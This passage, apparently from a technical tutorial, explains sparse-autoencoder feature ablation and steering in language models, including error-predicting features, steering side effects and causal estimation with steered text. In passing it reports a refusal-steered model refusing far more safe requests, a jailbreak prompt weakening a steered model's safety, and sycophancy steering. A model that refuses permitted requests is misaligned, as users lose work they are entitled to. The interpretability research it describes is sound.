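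How closely two SAEs agree on a feature's effect depends on the word. The Gemma Scope and BatchTopK features for Gemma 2 2B disturbed the same number of later layers, to within two, in 93% of cases for tokens from code and mathematics but in only 29% for function words. In layer 22, ablating the feature for "al", as in "et al.", lowered the token's score by 0.38 with one SAE and by 2.72 with the other.

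An ablation result therefore describes a feature of one SAE, and a claim about reliance should name that SAE and the edit. "Ablating this feature lowers the rudeness of the reply by 0.3" is a complete claim. "The model relies on its insults feature" would also require other SAEs to divide the signal in the same way, which they don't do even for single words.

### An audit of multiple-choice answers

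Wrong answers, like insults, are a more complex concept than single words. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) looked for features that predict when Gemma 3 1B and 4B will answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly, and then edited those features. They used eight datasets covering subjects such as medicine, science and common misconceptions. Probes on SAE features at the final prompt token distinguished wrong from correct answers with an average AUROC of 0.715.

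A feature can predict errors because of the format of the question. For example, if a model does badly when the correct answer is D, a feature that responds to the position of the answer will help a probe without having anything to do with knowledge. The researchers therefore presented each question in three prompt templates and in several answer orders, and screened the features for four artefacts:

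- whether activation depends on the letter of the correct answer;
- whether it depends on the template;
- whether it changes when the answers appear in a different order;
- whether it follows the topic, the length or the wording of the text.

The first two scores use η², the share of the variation in activation that group membership explains. If a feature's activation is always 3 when the correct answer is A and always 1 when it is B, η² is 1 because the letter explains all of the variation. Before computing η², the researchers subtract the average for each question within each template, so that differences between questions do not affect it.

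They convert each score to a percentile among the features tested, take the worst of the four, and exclude features above the 80th percentile. This screen is relative, so if most features depend heavily on format, the least affected ones pass even though they may still depend on it. Of the 55 features the researchers finally selected, 26 still carried a label for a possible artefact or semantic pattern.

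The procedure also checks a feature's sign, which the median rank ignores. If s is a feature's signed evidence from one probe, weighted by the quality of that probe, its consistency is

c = |Σ s| / Σ |s|

Evidence of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2 gives 0.6/1.0 = 0.6, the required minimum, so up to a fifth of the total evidence can point the other way. Of 81,304 candidates, 2,205 met all the requirements. The researchers took the top 300 and kept 55, mostly features whose decoder directions consistently favoured either the correct answer or the strongest wrong one.

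They edited these features on new questions by setting them to zero or to their mean, or by raising them by one, two or four standard deviations. They then measured the margin, which is the correct answer's score minus that of the highest-scoring wrong answer. Random features active in the same setting served as controls.

| | Selected features | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of margin change, edits to question or options | 0.187 | 0.146 |
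| Average size of margin change, edits to final prompt token | 0.154 | 0.237 |
| Wrong answers corrected, edits to question or options | 0.189% | 0.058% |
| Correct answers lost, edits to question or options | 0.158% | 0.089% |

The selected features had more influence than random ones when the researchers edited the question or the options, but less at the final token. The random features differed from the selected ones in edit size and in how often they activated. After the researchers adjusted for these and other differences, the selected features' advantage remained clear only for edits to the options.

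Editing the selected features rarely changed an answer. In 41,280 edits to the question or options, it corrected 35 wrong answers and made 36 correct answers wrong. The correction rate was higher than for random features, but the difference is less convincing because each feature was tested on each prompt with five edits, so the same combination of feature and prompt could count up to five times. The 35 corrections came from 14 combinations, and the random features' 8 corrections came from 8. The selected features therefore corrected an answer in 0.17% of combinations, and the random ones in 0.14%.

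The direction of the effect was also unreliable. The margin changed by an average absolute value of 0.158 for edits to the question and 0.216 for edits to the options, but the average signed changes were only 0.002 and −0.005 because movements towards and away from the correct answer almost cancelled out. The direction often changed when the researchers changed the template or the order of the answers, and the selected features were not clearly more consistent than random ones. A feature that favours the correct answer in one format and a wrong answer in another cannot be why the model makes mistakes.

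The researchers also adapted HalluSAE, a published method that uses SAE features to detect false answers. It had a stronger effect but the same weakness. At the final token, the features it chose changed the margin by 1.76 on average, more than seven times as much as random features, but did not correct clearly more answers than random features did. Of the 711 features its classifier used, 95.5% failed the artefact screen in every setting. The 711 features were active in a median of 58% of cases, compared with about 0.13% for the other two groups. So a feature can predict errors and strongly affect the answer scores while mostly reflecting the format of the question.

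These results come from two small models. The features were edited one at a time, so a combination of features might still explain the errors. Artefacts could similarly affect the council study, because a civility feature could track comment length, the format of a city's transcripts or how the prompt introduces the speaker.

### Controls for the "Insults" feature

To test whether the model relies on the "Insults" feature, the researcher can use pairs of rude and polite comments and measure how much more likely the model is to give a rude reply than a polite one. For each comment, the researcher replaces the feature's value with its value on the other comment in the pair. Copying the whole activation at the same tokens gives a reference effect for comparison.

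The random features should match "Insults" in how often they are active on these comments and in the length of the edit, which is the change in activation times the length of the decoder direction. With 99 such features, there is a 1% chance that "Insults" would have the largest effect of the 100 if it were no different from the rest. The 1% figure no longer holds if the researcher used the same comments to pick "Insults" from a list of candidates. The researcher should therefore choose the feature, layer and tokens using one set of comments and run the test on another, preferably from different cities.

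Rewording the prompt tests whether the direction of the effect is stable. The researcher could introduce each comment in four ways, for example as a transcript, a letter or a summary, without changing what the speaker wants. If the direction were random, all four versions would agree for about one comment in eight. Agreement well above that rate, and above the rate for the matched random features, would be evidence that the effect does not depend on the format.

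To check how much the result depends on the SAE, the researcher can repeat the edit with a second SAE trained on the same model and layer, using a feature that has a similar direction and is active on the same comments. Failing to find such a feature is not decisive, because in some models many features don't recur from one SAE to another. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, 87% and 92% of the 50 top-ranked features recurred for two Gemma 2 models, but only 4% to 39.5% did in several other models. Removing the strongest direction of variation from the activations before training the SAEs raised the share in those models to between 73% and 99.5%.

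If the two "Insults" features have different effects, the next step is to ablate all the insult features in each dictionary together. Similar effects for the two groups would support the claim that the model relies on information about insults, even though neither SAE isolates it in one feature. If ablating the group has little effect in both dictionaries, the researcher should look for backups among the remaining features before concluding that the model doesn't use this information.

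## Measuring what else an edit changes

Steering with the "Insults" feature changed a council member's position on leaf blowers before it changed the tone. This may not matter to a researcher who only wants rude replies, but it is a serious problem for one studying how readers react to rudeness, because the readers may be reacting to the new position.

### Why one direction moves several things

The insults and thanks directions overlap in the toy dictionary, so adding one unit of the insults direction to a comment that only thanks the council halves the encoder's activation for thanks.

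The same thing happens in later layers. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, approximates it with gradients. If uⱼ is the activation of feature *j* in a later layer, steering along d with strength *s* changes it by about

Δuⱼ ≈ s (∇uⱼ · d)

In a space with thousands of dimensions, most of these products are small, but the push *s* is large. If the activation has length 100 and the steering factor is 0.5, *s* is 50. A later feature whose gradient has length 1 and a cosine of 0.05 with d would then change by 2.5, and many features can have a cosine that large.

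Associations in the training text probably add to the problem. People who insult a speaker usually disagree with that speaker, so a model pushed towards insults may continue the text as someone who opposes the ban.

Duan steered four models with 300 features each, counted how many features in a later layer changed by more than 0.05, and divided that count by the size of the effect on the next-token scores. Statistics available before steering, such as how close a feature's direction is to its neighbours, helped predict which features would disturb the fewest others. In Llama 3.1 8B, the 25 features predicted to disturb the fewest averaged 0.209 on this measure, compared with 0.281 for the 25 predicted to disturb the most. The first group's effects were no more consistent across contexts, though, and the most useful statistic differed between models. The count also includes later features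 that ought to change, such as those for insulting words, so it measures how widely an effect spreads, not how much harm it does.

Sparsity seems to limit how much an edit changes besides its target. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) compared a sparse autoencoder with an otherwise identical one trained without a sparsity penalty. Steering through the one without the penalty moved the text's representation up to 4.9 times as far relative to non-target classes.

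### Lost competence

An edit can affect abilities unrelated to the feature. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse harmful requests more often. They collected the features active while it refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, and chose the one that raised refusals most reliably. They clamped that feature to 10 or 12 and compared the results with a system prompt that told the model to consider safety.

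| | No intervention | System prompt | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (WildGuard) | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe requests refused (WildGuard) | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| MMLU questions answered correctly | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| GSM8K problems solved | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Steering with a refusal feature understandably makes the model refuse more safe requests. Its lower scores on knowledge and mathematics are harder to explain, because the researchers found no case in which the steered model refused a benchmark question. It gave more wrong answers, and on MMLU it chose option C far more often than any other. The SAE's imperfect reconstruction can't be the cause, because the researchers kept the reconstruction error in place.

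O'Brien and colleagues also amplified a feature for Western philosophy. This could lower benchmark scores even more than amplifying the refusal feature, so the damage is not specific to refusal. The edited model also wrote that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. In Llama 3.1 8B, amplifying a refusal feature lowered the MMLU score from 68.0% to 59.1%.

A weaker edit can avoid most of this damage and still have side effects that would not show up in a test of fluency or general knowledge. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reports tests of 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet at strengths from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, the model kept most of its general knowledge. But within that range, turning up a feature for awareness of gender bias raised the model's gender-bias score by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%. Turning up a feature for opposition to abortion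 raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature for immigration raised it by only 3.9%.

### Choosing what to measure

Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, divide the checks into three kinds. General checks cover unrelated abilities, control checks cover behaviours close to the target, and robustness checks repeat the control checks on unfamiliar or hostile inputs. Each is measured as the steered model's score minus the unsteered model's.

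Their results illustrate why the third kind matters, although their steering methods do not use SAEs. They used a difference-in-means direction to stop an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from refusing harmless requests. The model's safety score fell by 0.04 on plain harmful requests, but by 0.28 when a jailbreak prompt preceded them.

Control checks need examples where the behaviour should stay the same. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) tested a direction meant to stop Llama 3 8B from agreeing with users just to please them. The direction also made the model agree less with true statements. Anyone who tested only the sycophantic answers would have missed this and counted the edit as a success.

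The broadest recent comparison is Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, which covers 23 methods, two of them based on SAE features. It measures eleven side effects, including losses in fluency, relevance, knowledge, mathematics and safety, and combines them into one score:

D = (1/11) Σⱼ (unsteered scoreⱼ − steered scoreⱼ) / rangeⱼ

Scores where lower is better have their sign flipped, so a positive D always means damage. In Gemma 2 9B, a learned method that adjusts its strength for each token raised the target concept's presence by 1.30 on a scale from 0 to 2. Its D was 0.12, meaning that the eleven measures got worse by an average of 12% of their range. No method that edits activations raised the concept's presence more than prompting did without also doing more damage.

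The two SAE methods were too weak for a useful comparison on Gemma 2 2B, where neither improved the combined score for concept, relevance and fluency by 0.1. Both models date from 2024, so newer models may respond differently. D can also be small despite a severe loss, because it is an average. If one of the eleven measures falls by its full range and the rest don't change, D is only 0.09.

For the council study, a researcher should therefore report each side effect separately. General checks would cover fluency and factual accuracy. Control checks would cover the position taken, the topic, the length, and any sarcasm or thanks. Robustness checks would repeat these on comments from other cities. The coherence score that Feldman and colleagues use can't replace these checks, because a reply that reverses its position in good English can still get the top score.

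### When the steered text is the treatment

For Feldman and colleagues, the steered feature is what experimenters call the treatment, and the readers' response is the outcome. They call a reply treated if its measured intensity is in the top fifth for that feature, and untreated if it is in the bottom fifth. They write the outcome as

Y = f(T, X⊥; ε)

where T is 1 for treated texts and 0 for untreated ones, X⊥ stands for everything else in the text that matters to readers, and ε is independent noise. The effect of interest is the average difference in Y if T changed and X⊥ stayed the same.

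Suppose raters score how strongly each reply opposes the ban, from 0 to 10. The high-intensity replies average 7 and the low-intensity ones average 4. Readers then say how much they agree with each reply, and their agreement follows

agreement = 6 − T − 0.2 × opposition

Insults lower agreement by 1 point, but average agreement is 1.6 points lower for the high-intensity replies (6 − 1 − 1.4 = 3.6) than for the low-intensity ones (6 − 0.8 = 5.2). The extra 0.6 comes from the positions the replies take, which lower agreement by 1.4 points in the high-intensity group and 0.8 in the low-intensity group. Randomly assigning replies to readers doesn't remove this extra difference, because it only makes the two groups of readers comparable, and the texts still differ in position.

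The researchers remove one source of imbalance by keeping only original comments that led to at least one reply in each group, and weighting the replies so that a comment with many replies counts no more than a comment with few. This balances the comments the model answered, but not the side effects of steering on its answers.

If the researcher only needs the effect of the whole edit, a simpler solution is to choose the steering strength at random for each comment and compare the average responses. This estimate includes the effect of the changed position, so it doesn't isolate the effect of insults.

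### Why a full embedding fails as a control

To isolate the insults, the researcher has to compare replies that are otherwise alike. An embedding of the whole text seems a convenient way to find such replies, because it captures position, topic and style without anyone having to list them.

The embedding also captures the insults. The intensity is a property of the text, so an embedding that contains everything about the text determines whether the reply is treated. A treated reply then has no untreated reply with the same embedding to compare it with. This violates the overlap (or positivity) assumption, which requires that both treated and untreated texts be possible for any value of the controls. In the experiments, full embeddings predicted the treatment almost perfectly on texts not used for training.

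A weaker embedding would restore some overlap, but it might also miss the position on the ban.

The estimation method shows what goes wrong numerically. Feldman and colleagues predict both the outcome and the treatment from the controls, subtract the predictions, and estimate the effect from what is left:

Y − predicted Y ≈ effect × (T − predicted T)

If a treated reply's predicted probability of treatment, based on its embedding, is 99%, T − predicted T is 0.01. An effect of 5 then shows up as only 0.05 in the outcome, half the standard deviation of the noise in their simulations. They also penalise large estimates, which probably pulls the result towards zero when so little variation is left.

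### Removing the treatment from the embedding

To fix this, they remove information about the treatment from the embedding before using it as a control. They first rotate the embeddings with principal component analysis, so that the first dimension captures as much of the variation between texts as possible, the second as much of the rest, and so on. They then try two methods.

- The dimension-by-dimension method predicts each dimension from the treatment and keeps only the difference between the actual and predicted values.
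- The other method drops the first principal component, which contained much of the information about the treatment.

The treatment has only two values, so the first method's prediction is close to each group's average. If one dimension recorded opposition to the ban, the method would subtract about 7 from the high-intensity replies and 4 from the low-intensity ones. An insulting reply that scored 8 and a polite one that scored 5 would both become 1.

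This restores overlap but removes the information needed to correct for the changed position. The method treats the two replies as equally opposed to the ban, although they differ by 3 points, and in this example it again estimates an effect of −1.6. Whenever the outcome depends linearly on the controls, subtracting the group averages leaves the difference between the groups in the estimated effect.

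Dropping the first component can work better, because the other components may still contain information about position. But if steering changes insults and position together, the first component may contain both, and dropping it would discard both.

Feldman and colleagues prove a limit on the remaining error. If τ is the true effect for texts with given controls and τ̃ is the value that the adjusted comparison estimates, then

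|τ − τ̃| ≤ 2Lδ

*L* is the most that the expected outcome can change when the rest of the text changes by one unit. δ is an upper limit on the average distance between the other features of treated and untreated texts with the same controls, when the two groups are paired as closely as possible. The proof also requires overlap.

In the example, each point of opposition changes agreement by 0.2, so L = 0.2. Replies that look the same after the subtraction still differ by 3 points, so δ = 3. The bound is 2Lδ = 2 × 0.2 × 3 = 1.2, and the actual error is 0.6. The proof in the paper's appendix gives the tighter bound Lδ, which is 0.6 here.

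The bound shows what good controls have to achieve, but a researcher can't calculate it from the embeddings alone because δ depends on unmeasured features. This is a practical reason to measure side effects first. If raters score each reply's position, the researcher can compare insulting and polite replies with the same score. In the example, this reduces δ to zero and gives an estimate of −1, provided that both kinds of reply exist at each score.

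### The semi-synthetic study

Feldman and colleagues tested the remedy on their 607,500 steered replies, 7,500 for each feature. They simulated each outcome from the residualised embedding, which has treatment information removed, and added a treatment effect that averaged 5. They repeated this with 200 combinations of linear and nonlinear functions and three embedding models.

The table gives the average size of the error in the estimated average effect. It separates features by their IC score, which combines the response to steering with the coherence of the text.

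| Features | Model | Full embedding | Dimension by dimension | First component dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC above 0.5 | Gemma 2 9B | 4.25 | 1.22 | 1.18 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 3.89 | 1.44 | 1.01 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 4.08 | 1.58 | 1.13 |
| IC below 0.5 | Gemma 2 9B | 2.33 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.76 | 0.47 | 1.07 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 1.78 | 379.38 | 0.80 |

For features with a high IC score, both methods removed most of the error. The root-mean-square error of the effects estimated for individual texts also fell, from about 4.5 to between 2.0 and 2.5. On the council data, the average error fell from 3.89 to 1.00 with the dimension-by-dimension method and to 0.78 with the method that removes the first component. An error of 1 is still a fifth of the true effect.

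The researchers suggest dropping the first component for features that steer well and using the dimension-by-dimension method for the others. The results for Gemma and Llama support this, but the dimension-by-dimension method failed on Qwen's low-scoring features, with an average error of 379. A researcher should therefore run both methods and distrust the estimate if their results differ widely.

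The simulation is also easier than a real study because its outcomes came from the residualised embeddings. The method therefore had access to everything about the text that affected the outcome, apart from the treatment. With real readers, the text's position on the ban would affect the outcome even if residualisation had removed it from the controls.

The comparison also lacks the most obvious baseline, the plain difference between the two groups' average outcomes. The dimension-by-dimension method leaves the controls with nearly the same average in both groups, so the artificial outcomes contain little confounding, and this difference would probably have been close to 5. The results are strong evidence against using the full embedding as a control, but they don't show that residualisation is better than using no controls.

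No human readers took part, so a test with readers is the natural next step. Writers could add an insult to some council replies and remove one from others, keeping the position, topic and length the same. Randomly assigning readers to these versions would give a benchmark for the effect of insults. The researcher could then estimate the same effect from steered replies in three ways: with no controls, with residualised embeddings, and with the raters' scores for position and other side effects. The method whose estimate is closest to the benchmark would be the best one for this feature.
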